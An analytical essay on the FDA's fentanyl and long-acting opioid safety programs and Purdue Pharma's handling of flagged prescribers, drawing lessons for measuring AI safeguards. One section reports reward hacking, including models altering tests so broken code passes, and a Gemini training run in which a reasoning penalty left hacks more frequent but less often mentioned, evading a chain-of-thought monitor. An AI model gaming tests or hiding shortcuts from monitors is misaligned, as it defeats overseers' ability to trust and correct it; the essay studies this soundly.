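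Half the patients fell outside the rule even though 87 percent of doctors knew it, partly because the survey counted doctors and the claims analysis counted patients. Suppose that 87 doctors out of 100 follow the rule and treat five patients each, while the other 13 ignore it and treat 33 each. Then about half the patients are in danger. A survey that gives every doctor equal weight is badly suited to finding a few heavy prescribers. The Medicare study gives some reason to think that prescribing did become concentrated. Total TIRF prescriptions fell at first, then rose by 2 percent a month from mid-2013 until they were close to their old level, even though fewer doctors were writing them.

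The number of people who died as a result is unknown. The manufacturers' 48-month data included 291 deaths associated with TIRF drugs, and the Inspector General says as many as 57 percent of them may have involved off-label use. In almost all of those cases, nobody recorded why the patient was taking the drug. The confirmed off-label share was 3.9 percent. Adverse-event reports did not record whether the patient was opioid-tolerant, so they could not be used to answer the most important safety question. The FDA's own analysis suggested that abuse had risen relative to the number of prescriptions, but the agency later realised that the data were inflated.

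### The FDA asks for more data

Rollman and colleagues date the manufacturers' reports and the FDA's replies as follows.

| Report | Submitted | FDA reply | What the FDA asked for or concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-month | 27 December 2013 | 21 August 2014 | Track prescriptions to non-tolerant patients; ask doctors why they prescribe for chronic non-cancer pain |
| 36-month | 26 December 2014 | 3 August 2015 | Analyse claims data on tolerance; add the survey question requested a year earlier |
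| 48-month | 28 December 2015 | 10 November 2016 | Analyse claims in more detail and by product; meet to discuss doctors' low awareness of the label |
| 60-month | 28 December 2016 | 4 December 2017 | Validate the method of measuring tolerance; analyse harm to non-tolerant patients. The program was not meeting its overall goal or most of its objectives |

These replies took seven to eleven months, though the FDA's goal was six. The Inspector General gives earlier completion dates for two of the reviews, June 2014 and June 2016, perhaps because it used the date the internal review ended rather than the date of the letter to the manufacturers. It also dates the 36-month review to July 2014, five months before the manufacturers submitted the report, which must be an error. The manufacturers received the November 2016 letter only seven weeks before they filed their next report, and they had to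 supply the analysis by product in a supplement.

The Inspector General attributes the pattern partly to the FDA's reliance on scientifically robust data. The FDA had some reason to be cautious, since a wrong number could have led it to restrict a drug that some dying patients needed, and the claims method did need checking. But the program stayed largely as it was while the FDA waited, so the delay left patients at risk. After seeing that roughly half the recipients might not be tolerant, the FDA could have restored the old signed statement while it checked the method. The Inspector General had recommended in 2013 that the agency not wait for the next assessment before deciding whether a program was meeting its goals.

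### No improper prescribing found

The manufacturers' group also had to catch doctors who broke the rules. Under its non-compliance plan, prescribing to a non-tolerant patient was a violation, and the group could warn doctors, suspend them or remove them from the program. In August 2014 the FDA asked the group to track how often doctors prescribed to non-tolerant patients.

From the 24-month report to the 60-month report, the group found no improper prescribing and removed no doctor for it, even as its own claims analyses pointed to thousands of non-tolerant patients. To police prescribing, it relied on program reports, calls to its call centre, events that manufacturers or contractors passed on, outreach to the people involved, and the enrolment database, but not on insurance claims. Doctors rarely call to report their own prescriptions, and patients may not know that anything is wrong.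 A random audit of a few hundred patients' pharmacy records would probably have turned up cases in the first year.

The group also had a conflict of interest, because every doctor it removed was a customer of the companies it represented. The documents don't show that it deliberately ignored problems. It may have followed a plan that was never likely to find many, in which case the plan was badly designed and formal compliance with it made the failure worse. The FDA could have penalized the manufacturers but never did.

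One of those companies, Insys Therapeutics, made Subsys, a fentanyl spray covered by the program. In May 2019 a federal jury convicted the company's founder and four other executives of a racketeering conspiracy. According to the Inspector General, they bribed medical practitioners to prescribe Subsys off-label.

A program that relies on knowledge tests and signatures can hardly detect bribery. A bribed doctor can complete the training, sign every form and answer every survey question correctly, because none of these depends on why the doctor chose the drug. Pooled reports made detection even harder by combining data on Subsys with data on competing products. FDA officials told the Inspector General that opioid manufacturers had made a good-faith effort to meet their program requirements. Perhaps most had, but the reviewers were looking at training and survey results, which a company could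 supply while paying doctors to ignore the training. The Inspector General recommended that the reviewers also seek information from the FDA office that monitors drug promotion.

### Off-label use and the new program

In August 2018 the FDA took the evidence to its outside advisers. It told them that the program was meant to make sure patients were opioid-tolerant, not necessarily to restrict off-label prescribing. The advisers were divided over whether to change the program to reduce off-label use, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA To Require Patient Registry For Transmucosal Fentanyl Products*.

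The FDA's position is partly sound. Off-label prescribing is generally legal, and an opioid-tolerant patient with severe back pain faces less immediate danger from a TIRF drug than a non-tolerant patient with cancer. But the program's stated goal was to get the drugs only to appropriate patients, doctors were taught in its compulsory training that this meant people with breakthrough cancer pain, and the FDA had asked about off-label use for years. The FDA's argument also doesn't account for the tolerance figures, which showed that the program was missing even the narrower aim of limiting the drugs to opioid-tolerant patients.

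In March 2019 the FDA told the manufacturers of nine TIRF products to change the program. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that Scott Gottlieb, the FDA commissioner at the time, acknowledged there might be "a disconnect between prescriber knowledge and prescribing behavior". The manufacturers submitted a proposal in July 2019, then switched contractors, which added to the delay. The FDA approved the new version on 23 December 2020, and it took full effect on 29 March 2021, nine years after the original program started.

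Doctors must now document the patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* adds that pharmacies must check for changes in tolerance each time they dispense the drug. A program notice to pharmacies (TIRF REMS, 2021) suggests using the pharmacy's own records or a state prescription monitoring database. This is an improvement because a pharmacist with access to such a database can see whether the patient has been filling other opioid prescriptions, rather than relying on the doctor's word.

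The program also enrols every outpatient in a registry, which tracks overdoses, abuse and accidental exposure. The new forms record what kind of pain the patient has, so the FDA can monitor off-label use. However, the manufacturers' proposed goals no longer included getting the drugs only to appropriate patients. One proposed goal was to reduce the risk of overdose by "requiring documentation of opioid tolerance", but a program could produce all the required documents without reducing overdoses.

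Fleischman, who had led the Medicare study, was not very hopeful about the changes. He told Psychiatric News that the FDA cannot stop doctors from prescribing off-label. He said it can only pursue companies that market such uses, and such marketing is hard to prove. He wanted regulators to monitor these programs in real time and intervene quickly when they fail.

It is hard to tell how well the redesign has worked. The HHS Office of Inspector General had recommended that the FDA use the registry to watch for off-label prescribing and dangerous switches between drugs, and the Inspector General's office marked that recommendation as implemented in April 2024. That status reflects what the FDA does with the data and is little evidence of what doctors now prescribe. TIRF prescriptions had already fallen sharply by 2019, before the changes took effect. The FDA has also posted a notice about a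 discontinuation of TIRF medicines, which it says it did not request, and any shrinkage of the market makes it harder to compare prescribing before and after the redesign.

### Fewer words about shortcuts, more shortcuts

Developers of AI models also use a proxy. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that text for signs of misbehaviour. One common problem is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might alter the test so that the broken program passes. The model often mentions the trick in its written reasoning, which makes it easy to find.

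*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

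A rough calculation shows how far the two measures diverged. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted words would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

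Google also looked at a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But it was one small run and not part of any model Google released, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, and under this penalty a shortcut scored better when the model didn't mention it, so the model need not have intended to deceive. The fentanyl program created a milder version of the same incentive, because doctors could prescribe only if they declared the right understanding, whatever they did afterward.

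If a law required developers to report how often their monitors caught a model discussing a shortcut, a developer could truthfully report a 61 percent improvement after a run like this one. Google found the problem because it also examined the solutions, much as the FDA learned about non-tolerant patients from pharmacy dispensing records. But insurers and Medicare held those records, so Fleischman's team could study them without going through the drug makers. Normally only the developer has the solutions from a training run, so an outsider who wants to compare them with the reasoning has to ask the developer for both.

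## The long-acting opioid program: a goal that could not be measured

Insurance records eventually showed where the fentanyl program was failing, but the FDA's much larger program for long-acting opioids never produced such clear evidence. After five years, the agency could not tell whether the program had prevented any addiction, overdoses or deaths.

The program was not evaluable, meaning that nobody had set it up to show whether it worked. An evaluable program needs a measurable outcome, baseline data from before it began, a record of who took part, and a comparison group to show what would have happened without it. The long-acting opioid program had some baseline data but no good comparison group, and the manufacturers could not see which doctors had taken part.

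### Voluntary courses paid for by manufacturers

Extended-release and long-acting (ER/LA) opioids, such as OxyContin and fentanyl skin patches, are for pain so severe that a patient needs an opioid around the clock for a long time. Immediate-release opioids, by contrast, wear off within hours.

The FDA approved the ER/LA program on 9 July 2012. Its goal was to reduce addiction, unintentional overdose and death resulting from inappropriate prescribing, misuse and abuse, while keeping the drugs available to patients in pain. The FDA set no target for how far any of these harms should fall.

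The main tool was education. Manufacturers gave grants to accredited continuing education organisations for doctors, which built courses from an FDA outline. The first course opened in February 2013. Doctors could keep prescribing without taking a course.

The FDA estimated that there were 320,000 prescribers of extended-release and long-acting (ER/LA) opioids, and wanted 60 percent of them (192,000) to complete a course within four years of the first one. By the end of February 2017, 88,316 had done so, which was 46 percent of the target and 27.6 percent of all prescribers (Cerny, Ajao and Wong, 2018, *60-Month Assessment Report Review*, an internal FDA document). About 120,000 more people finished a course but did not count towards the target, because the FDA counted only registered prescribers who had written an ER/LA prescription in the past year.

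The manufacturers said that many participants never took the final test, that doctors were confused about which courses counted, and that other opioid courses competed with theirs. After the 24-month report they promised a publicity campaign, but had not carried it out by the 60-month report.

### Two measures out of eight

*Evaluation of the Extended-Release/Long-Acting Opioid Prescribing Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Heyward, Olson and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs the program's first five years from 9,739 pages of documents, more than a third of which the researchers had to appeal to get. One of them, Joshua Sharfstein, was a former senior FDA official and an unpaid witness for Baltimore in its lawsuit against opioid manufacturers. But the FDA's own reviewers reached much the same conclusion about the evidence.

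The FDA and the manufacturers had agreed on eight measures. In its 36-month and 48-month reviews, the FDA found that it had enough information to judge only two of them.

| Measure | What the manufacturers submitted | Could the FDA judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribers trained | Number who completed a course | Yes |
| Quality of the courses | Audits of at least a tenth of courses | Yes |
| Doctors' knowledge | Surveys of trained and supposedly untrained doctors | No. The two groups were not comparable |
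| Patients' knowledge | Surveys of patients | No. Respondents did not resemble patients in general |
| Addiction, overdose and death | Insurance data, death records and surveys of drug abuse | No. Nothing connected the outcomes to the training |
| Amount prescribed | National prescription totals | No. The decline began before the program |
| Inappropriate prescribing | Starting doses, early refills and patients' opioid tolerance | No. The records lacked the clinical details |
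| Patients' access to the drugs | Prescribing by specialty, and surveys | No. The first analyses were not useful, and the 48-month report had none |

The two measures that the FDA could judge both recorded activity, and a doctor could take a flawless course and still prescribe exactly as before. The courses followed the FDA's outline closely, but between 10 and 31 percent of those audited, depending on the year, failed to disclose their funding or resolve conflicts of interest. The manufacturers replied that these lapses did not materially change what the courses taught.

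The surveys had the same self-selection problem as those in the fentanyl program. The response rate among patients fell from 21.5 percent in the 24-month report to 3.4 percent in the 60-month report. Much of the drop came from sending 12,911 invitations instead of 1,923 and getting about the same number of replies, but 443 volunteers are still a poor sample of millions of patients. The FDA asked for a different source of patients, but the next report used the same one.

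Trained doctors scored about 85 percent on the knowledge survey, compared with 80 percent for the others. The survey had no scores from before the course, so the trained doctors may have known more to start with. In the 48-month survey, a third of the doctors recruited as an untrained comparison group said they had already taken one of the courses, though nobody could check whether they had.

In February 2013, the month the first course opened, the HHS Office of Inspector General warned the FDA that it had no reliable way to assess whether its safety programs worked.

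### What falling prescriptions could show

Average quarterly prescriptions for ER/LA opioids were 6.9 percent lower while the program was active than before it began. Prescriptions for immediate-release opioids, which had no such program, fell by 15.6 percent. If ER/LA prescriptions had fallen at the same rate, they would have been about 9 percent lower than they were.

This comparison is weak evidence that the program made things worse, because other factors affected the two kinds of drug differently. A state rule that limits painkillers after minor surgery, for example, would mostly affect immediate-release drugs. The courses may also have made doctors more careful with every opioid, in which case the comparison would understate the program's benefit. The figures are consistent with a program that helped a little, did nothing or did some harm.

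National totals were a poor measure of the course's effect anyway. Suppose each doctor who took the course wrote 10 percent fewer ER/LA prescriptions as a result, which would be impressive. If those doctors wrote 27.6 percent of all ER/LA prescriptions, the national total would fall by only 2.8 percent, and by less in the early years. Other changes were much larger. Cerny and Harris (2017), in *48-Month FDA Assessment Report*, noted that ER/LA prescriptions from primary care doctors had fallen by 17.6 percent while those from nurse practitioners had risen by 38.3 percent.

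The evidence on overdoses was just as hard to read, as Cerny and colleagues describe it:

- Among ER/LA patients with commercial insurance, opioid overdoses and poisonings were more common after the program began than before. The previous year's report had shown a slight fall.
- Among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, they were less common.
- In Florida, Oregon and Washington, average death rates from ER/LA opioids were lower after the program began, but they seemed to be rising again while it was running. The documents that Heyward and colleagues obtained did not explain why the manufacturers had chosen those three states.
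- Nationally, the death rate from prescription opioid overdoses was increasing.

Several other federal and state efforts against opioid abuse were under way at the same time, so neither the Medicaid figures, which favored the program, nor the national ones, which did not, were strong evidence of its effect. Pink Sheet's *Opioid REMS* reported in 2016 that the surveillance data offered little evidence of better safety but did not show that the program was ineffective.

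Insurance and pharmacy records also did not reliably show whether individual prescriptions were safe. Like the fast-acting fentanyl drugs, some ER/LA products are only for opioid-tolerant patients. Depending on the product, between 27 and 79 percent of prescriptions for these products went to patients who did not seem to be tolerant. The method had the same blind spots as in the fentanyl program. It could also err in the other direction, by counting people as tolerant if they filled a prescription after dental work but never took most of the pills.

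In its 60-month review, the FDA stopped asking the manufacturers for formal before-and-after comparisons and asked for simple trends instead. Dropping the comparisons was reasonable in one sense, because they could not measure the program's effect, but Heyward and colleagues criticise the agency for giving up on measuring it when better study designs were available.

### Comparing trained and untrained doctors

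The obvious design was to track prescriptions by doctors who took a course and by similar doctors who did not. Suppose the trained doctors went from 100 ER/LA prescriptions a month to 80, while the untrained doctors went from 100 to 90. Half of the trained doctors' reduction would probably have happened anyway, and the course might explain the other half. Researchers could then have compared overdoses between the two groups of patients.

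The FDA suggested studies of this kind in its 36-month review. One obstacle was that the manufacturers did not have the list of doctors who had completed the courses, according to Pink Sheet's *Opioid Continuing Education Rules Hamper REMS Assessments*. There are good reasons to keep this list from the companies that fund the courses, since their sales teams could use it. But an independent contractor could have matched the names to prescription records and given the manufacturers and the FDA only the totals.

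Smaller projects have done similar work. *Impact evaluation of a brief online training module on physician use* describes a course in Maryland on checking the state's database of controlled prescriptions. The researchers retrieved database records for 137 of the 150 people who completed it. In Southern California, *Opioid prescriptions following behavioral health training among primary care providers* compared 38 doctors who had completed a one-year fellowship with 142 who had not. After the training, the fellowship graduates wrote about 0.2 fewer opioid prescriptions per patient per quarter than expected. The fellowship was much more intensive than the ER/LA courses, so this result is weak evidence of whether those courses worked, but it does show that the comparison was feasible.

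The review *Efficacy of interventions targeted at physician prescribers of opioids* includes a trial of TOPCARE, a program that combined training with electronic tools for managing patients. Prescribing fell in both the trained group and the control group, but more in the trained group. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the training with the whole reduction.

Doctors who volunteer for a safety course may already be more careful than those who don't. Comparing each doctor's prescribing before and after the course would remove some of that bias, but careful doctors may also be cutting back faster. Random assignment is the best solution, and it need not deny anyone the course. In the summer of 2016, the manufacturers' letters about the training reached about 103,000 newly registered prescribers. A contractor could have delayed a random half of those letters by six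 months and compared the two groups. The experiment would have cost little, though the difference might have been too small to detect if few doctors responded to the letters.

Pink Sheet's *REMS Assessment Challenges Shine Through In Opioids Review* reported that the FDA's outside advisers, who discussed the program in May 2016, wanted studies that followed doctors over time and possibly a randomised trial. That September the manufacturers submitted a proposal to compare trained and untrained doctors. In February 2018, five and a half years after the program began, the FDA was still asking them for a revised proposal.

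### Reviews that arrived too late

Part of the delay came from the FDA. It took about a year, double its target, to review the report the manufacturers submitted in July 2015. It then told them to find other data sources and carry out new analyses.

The manufacturers filed their next report in September 2016. The HHS Office of Inspector General says they had five weeks to respond to the criticism. The dates in the FDA's review suggest about nine, since the FDA sent its letter on 7 July and the reports arrived between 7 and 9 September. Even with an extension from the FDA, either period was too short to design and run a serious new study, and the September report relied largely on methods that the FDA had just called inadequate.

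The same thing happened with the September 2016 report. The FDA finished reviewing it in August 2017, a month after the next report had arrived. It decided to combine its comments on the two reports and sent some preliminary ones in October, but the manufacturers did not receive the full set until February 2018, so they could not correct the problems in the 48-month report until the 72-month report.

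The FDA blamed a lack of staff. In 2020 it told the Inspector General that one team of six specialists led the review of about 50 such reports a year, many of them long and complex. Without more people, it wrote, "we will never attain the goal of timely review". This explanation is believable, but it also means the FDA had required more evidence than it could review in time to act on it.

### A new goal and the argument over compulsory training

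In September 2018 the FDA replaced the program with one that also covered immediate-release opioids. Pink Sheet's *Opioid REMS Increases Nearly Six-Fold As US FDA Adds Immediate-Release Products* put the new total at 347 products. The goal also changed, from reducing serious harm to educating prescribers and other health care providers about treating and monitoring patients with pain.

There is a case for giving a program a goal that it can control, because overdoses have many causes and a course for doctors can affect only some of them. But as the Inspector General points out, education does not necessarily reduce misuse and abuse, so the new program could meet its goal while harm increased. Adding immediate-release opioids to the program also removed a rough comparison group, because they had been the only large group of opioids outside it.

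Training remained voluntary, although the FDA's advisers had voted almost unanimously in 2016 to make it compulsory for people who prescribe ER/LA opioids. The FDA's main stated reasons for not requiring it were the burden on health care and patients' access to pain relief.

The FDA argued that compulsory training under a REMS would need a closed system, in which a pharmacist checks that the doctor has had the training before dispensing each prescription. The fentanyl program did this with about 9,000 active prescribers. For all opioid painkillers, about 67,000 pharmacies might have to check on 1.5 million prescribers, and pharmacies dispensed about 154 million such prescriptions in 2019. A pharmacist could turn away a patient in severe pain because of a doctor's missing paperwork. The FDA preferred to tie training to doctors' DEA registration, and said its advisers also wanted a method that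 did not rely on pharmacists.

The Inspector General replied that doctors control access to these drugs and need unbiased, up-to-date training. At least 40 states already required some opioid education for a medical licence, so the FDA could accept those courses and reduce the burden. The FDA answered that someone would still have to verify the courses. The Inspector General then suggested more active outreach by manufacturers and work with the states that had no requirement.

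The FDA had the better argument about the method, and the Inspector General's last suggestions would not have made training compulsory under the program. But the burden on pharmacies does not explain why the FDA couldn't measure the effect of voluntary courses. Voluntary training is easier to evaluate in one respect, because it leaves many untrained doctors for comparison.

Congress later adopted the approach the FDA had preferred. Under the Medication Access and Training Expansion Act, part of a 2023 spending law, anyone who applies for or renews a DEA registration must have completed at least eight hours of training on substance use disorders. The program's courses count towards those hours, according to the FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. Doctors renew at different times, so the requirement reached some before others, and researchers could compare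 the two groups.

### The program in 2026

The successor program still does not require anyone to take its courses. Since March 2025, manufacturers have also had to supply prepaid envelopes to pharmacies that ask for them, so patients can post unused opioids back for disposal. In its latest outline for the courses, the FDA (2026) gives the program's goal as mitigating the risks of addiction, abuse and misuse. That sounds closer to the original goal, but manufacturers' duties are still to provide courses, counselling information and ways to dispose of the drugs. The FDA's public page on the program has no figures on how many people have completed the courses or what effect they have had.

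Opioid use has fallen since the change. Psychiatric News' *Opioid Dispensing Continues to Decline* (2026) reports that total doses fell by an average of 7.6 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, a total drop of more than a third. Deaths from prescription opioids fell by 20 percent between 2023 and 2024. The program may have contributed to these declines, but dispensing has been falling for more than a decade, and the national totals can't isolate the effect of the courses.

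### A comparison group for AI safeguards

An AI developer that adds a safeguard can make the same mistake. Suppose it introduces a filter against scam messages in March, and by June its reviewers find 30 percent fewer scams. The filter may have worked, but scammers may also have moved to a rival's model or learned to word their requests so that the reviewers miss them.

A staged release could help separate these explanations. Software companies often give a new feature to a small share of users first, in case it has faults. If a developer chose that share at random, the users still waiting would form a comparison group. Suppose 100,000 accounts get the filter and another 100,000 wait a month. Reviewers who do not know which accounts have the filter find scams on 120 accounts with it and 200 without it. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the filter probably cut the number of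 accounts used for scams by about 40 percent. If the number in the waiting group had also fallen since the previous month, the developer would know that something besides the filter was changing.

The developer would have to count scams the same way in both groups. It could not rely on the filter's own tally, which would omit any scam the filter failed to recognise. Scammers with several accounts could also distort the comparison by moving to accounts without the filter. This would make the waiting group look worse and the filter look more effective than it will be once everyone has it. Keeping all accounts from one organisation, or all that share a payment card, in the same group would help.

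This method suits common, moderate harms. If one account in ten million seeks help with a biological weapon, a trial with 200,000 accounts will almost certainly include none. Developers would also find it hard to justify leaving half the users without a safeguard against something that dangerous. For such risks, they have to rely more on tests in which people or models play the attacker.

Google's comparison of two Gemini training runs used similar logic, but it did not measure how a safeguard affects misuse of a released model. A developer can measure this more easily for common misuse than the opioid manufacturers could, because it can have both the list of accounts with the safeguard and the records of what people did with those accounts. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory could probably report the 30 percent fall in scams without a comparison group. A regulator that wants a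 comparison group has to ask for it before the release is complete, because afterwards there may be no accounts left without the filter.

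## Purdue: flagged doctors, marketing and assurances to regulators

The FDA spent years asking for data that would show how dangerously doctors were prescribing opioids. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, already had the names of many doctors worth investigating. Its sales representatives visited them, saw patients queuing for prescriptions, heard complaints from local pharmacists and sent written reports to headquarters. Purdue stopped visiting some of these doctors but not others. According to federal prosecutors, in thousands of cases it did not report what it had learned to any authority and kept earning money from the prescriptions.

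The fentanyl and long-acting opioid programs failed largely because the makers measured the wrong things. Purdue had useful evidence but withheld it from the DEA. Its marketing also undermined the safety message because a sales representative could undo in a short visit what a doctor had learned from a label or training course.

### One sentence on the label

The FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995. The tablet releases oxycodone slowly, so patients take it every 12 hours instead of every six. Purdue's studies showed it was as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone, but an FDA reviewer concluded, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." According to the Justice Department's *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007), which a Purdue affiliate signed, the company had no clinical studies showing that OxyContin was less addictive or less open to abuse.

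OxyContin's approved label stated that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The sentence did not identify who believed this or why. The slow release worked only if people swallowed the tablet whole, because crushing it released a 12-hour dose at once.

To promote OxyContin, Purdue increased its sales force from 318 representatives to 671, and the number of doctors on their lists rose from 33,000 to 94,000. Representatives earned an average salary of $55,000 and yearly bonuses of $15,000 to $240,000. These figures appear in *Harmful Marketing*, a paper on marketing as a cause of ill health, which takes them from a 2009 article by Van Zee. The Conversation reports that the average bonus was larger than the salary, and that OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to about 6.2 million in 2002.

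GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2003) found that Purdue had encouraged doctors, including those in primary care, to use OxyContin as a first opioid for moderate to severe non-cancer pain. By 2003 nearly half of OxyContin prescribers worked in primary care.

Purdue's analyses showed that doctors prescribed more of its products when representatives visited and less when the visits stopped. Sales might still have grown with less marketing, because doctors were also under pressure to treat pain they had previously neglected. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* cites research by Alpert and colleagues that gives OxyContin's launch and marketing a leading role in the growth of overdose deaths. The same paper describes survey research from Purdue's files on states that required doctors to use special triplicate forms for strong opioids. The forms discouraged prescribing,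 partly because doctors worried about government oversight.

### What the company admitted in 2007

On 10 May 2007 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia announced in a news release that Purdue's affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, and three executives had pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin. Misbranding includes selling a drug with false or misleading labelling, which in law covers brochures and other sales material. The company admitted that some of its supervisors and employees had acted with intent to defraud or mislead. The executives pleaded guilty as the officers responsible for preventing the conduct, but did not agree that they had known about all of it.

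Most of the claims that Purdue admitted making were that OxyContin was less addictive, less open to abuse or less likely to cause withdrawal than other painkillers. Some later accounts instead describe the offence as selling OxyContin as non-addictive. Comparative claims are harder for a doctor to dismiss, because the company making them acknowledges some risk.

For example, Purdue's representatives told some doctors that drug users would find it harder to extract the oxycodone for injection. The company's own study had found that users could extract about 68 percent of it from a crushed tablet.

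Purdue also revived a claim that it had told the FDA it had deleted. In October 1995 Purdue sent the agency draft advertising with the claim that OxyContin gave steadier blood levels, with "fewer 'peaks and valleys'", than immediate-release oxycodone. The draft included a graph of OxyContin alone. FDA staff suggested showing both drugs so that readers could compare them, and in January 1996 Purdue replied that it had deleted the claim. But at a training session in December 1998, a pharmacist working for Purdue showed its district sales managers a graph that did not use the clinical data, and falsely told them that steadier levels meant less euphoria and less potential for abuse. From about 1999, some new representatives drew their own versions of the graph during training. If a representative sketched one in a doctor's office, the FDA could hardly review it as it would a brochure.

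The company also used a study of 106 arthritis patients to reassure doctors about withdrawal. A March 2000 article about the study, drafted with help from Purdue staff, suggested that patients on low doses could stop without tapering. Purdue sent it to its whole sales force that June. In February 2001 an internal review listed 11 patients with possible withdrawal symptoms. An employee asked whether to write up the finding or whether it would "add to the current negative press", and a supervisor advised against writing it up. Between that review and the end of June, Purdue gave its sales representatives another 10,615 copies of the article.

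Purdue agreed to these facts, so they are firmer evidence than the allegations in most lawsuits. It also promised, in a separate *Non-Prosecution Agreement*, not to contradict them in public.

### Reports of concern and Region Zero

Purdue, by then bankrupt, pleaded guilty again in November 2020. The charges are in the Justice Department's *Information* (2020), a type of charging document that prosecutors can use when a defendant gives up the right to have a grand jury consider the case. Purdue accepted a shorter and more cautious account of the facts in a schedule to its *Plea Agreement* (2020).

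Both documents describe an internal program that Purdue set up in 2002 to detect abuse and diversion. It worked like this:

1. Sales representatives and other field staff had to send headquarters a "report of concern" if they saw or heard signs of trouble. Examples include long queues, very short appointments and people without a licence signing prescriptions.
2. Senior employees reviewed the report alongside notes from earlier visits, the doctor's prescribing history and licence records. Purdue also searched prescription data for unusual patterns.
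3. The reviewers told the sales force to "continue calling" or "cease calling" on the doctor. Purdue called the no-visit list "Region Zero".
4. The company could then notify medical boards, regulators or the police.

Prosecutors said the program required the fourth step where appropriate, but in the facts that Purdue accepted, the program provided only that the company "could" take such steps. The Information relies on Purdue's general duty to maintain effective controls against diversion and on its failure to follow its own policy. It cites no rule setting a deadline for Purdue to report a suspicious doctor.

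Between 2007 and 2018, the program received reports or reviewed data about roughly 6,500 prescribers and pharmacies. According to the Information, Purdue continued to promote its opioids to more than a hundred prescribers despite signs that they were diverting drugs. For hundreds more, it stopped sales visits but kept honouring savings cards, which reduce what a patient pays at the pharmacy. In thousands of other cases, it stopped marketing but did not report the prescriber, often waiting until prosecutors had charged the doctor or the doctor had lost the power to prescribe.

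Flagged prescribers brought Purdue more than $100 million a year. Its executives sometimes told the board how many prescriptions each one had written and how much money those prescriptions earned.

In its plea, Purdue accepted that it had enough information about more than a hundred prescribers that it should have reported them or stopped visiting them. A company that reviews 6,500 names will make mistakes, and a hundred or so bad decisions to keep visiting would be a small share. But according to the GAO, Purdue had referred some suspect doctors to the authorities by 2003. It knew how to make a referral, which makes its later silence harder to excuse.

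The program also depended on sales representatives who had a financial reason not to file reports. The Justice Department's civil *Settlement Agreement* with Purdue describes bonuses tied to the number of OxyContin prescriptions their doctors wrote, and corrective plans for staff who missed their targets. Purdue denied the agreement's allegations, except those it admitted in its guilty plea. Many representatives filed reports anyway, and at least two told headquarters that they no longer wanted to visit a particular doctor.

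### Prescriber-1

The Information describes ten prescribers without naming them. The first worked in Nevada and was one of the high-volume prescribers Purdue called "Super Core". Representatives visited this doctor at least 422 times between January 2007 and February 2018, or about once every ten days.

The first report of concern reached headquarters on 21 October 2009. A pharmacist had complained that the doctor's patients were selling their prescriptions and that the doctor, when told, refused to change anything. Purdue continued to visit the doctor after receiving the report.

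A second report followed on 23 June 2010. A pharmacy manager said people called the doctor the "Candyman" for immediately putting every patient on the highest possible dose. He said other pharmacists cringed when the name came up at meetings. Eight days later, a representative reported that one of the doctor's former patients had been taking 400 milligrams of OxyContin a day. During the review that followed, senior staff learned that a representative had seen a nurse, who had no authority to prescribe opioids, writing prescriptions while the doctor was away.

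Purdue put the doctor in Region Zero on 2 August 2010. On 7 August a marketing executive asked whether the company could still send savings cards. A senior employee in the detection program replied, "We have mailed savings coupons to region zero doctors, depending on the circumstances." Patients redeemed at least 80 cards linked to the doctor while the doctor was on the list.

A year later, in August 2011, a marketing representative asked whether any new information would allow visits to resume, and mentioned that competitors were calling on the doctor. On 10 October a senior employee recommended resuming them. The memorandum acknowledged that the doctor let an unsupervised nurse treat patients and write prescriptions for controlled drugs. One justification given in a draft was that the doctor's opioid prescribing had fallen substantially. The visits resumed that day on Purdue's instructions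 and continued until the company disbanded its opioid sales force in February 2018.

From the first report onward, Purdue visited this doctor about 371 times, redeemed roughly 256 savings cards and took in more than $4.9 million from the doctor's OxyContin prescriptions. It never reported the doctor to the DEA or any other agency. The Information mentions no criminal charge against Prescriber-1, so the case is evidence of what Purdue knew and did, not proof that the doctor committed a crime.

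### Other doctors on the list

Several of the other cases did end in convictions.

| Doctor | What Purdue learned | What Purdue did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber-2, New York | In 2014, a former assistant called many of the patients drug seekers | A reviewer recommended ending visits and telling the DEA, but colleagues reversed this within hours | Conviction in 2018 |
| Prescriber-3, Alabama | A law enforcement investigation, then a rate of 5,000 to 6,000 opioid prescriptions a month | Kept visiting until the doctor gave up a medical licence in 2013 | Guilty plea in 2016 |
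| Prescriber-4, Michigan | A law enforcement raid on the doctor's office in 2012 | Kept visiting until the doctor's indictment in 2014; also used the doctor as a paid speaker | Guilty plea in 2016 |
| Prescriber-6, Ohio | Pharmacists' complaints from 2004, then a medical board complaint about extreme doses | Stopped visiting in 2009 and resumed in 2015 | Indictment in 2019 |
| Prescriber-10, New York | In 2003, that investigators had cleared the doctor but said he prescribed "too much"; in 2014, that federal agents had removed files | Stopped visiting the doctor in 2014 but kept visiting ten colleagues at the same clinic | Guilty plea in 2020 |

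Six of the ten doctors pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial, and prosecutors indicted a seventh. The prosecutors chose these ten cases to support their charges, so the figures are weak evidence of how many of the 6,500 people named were criminals.

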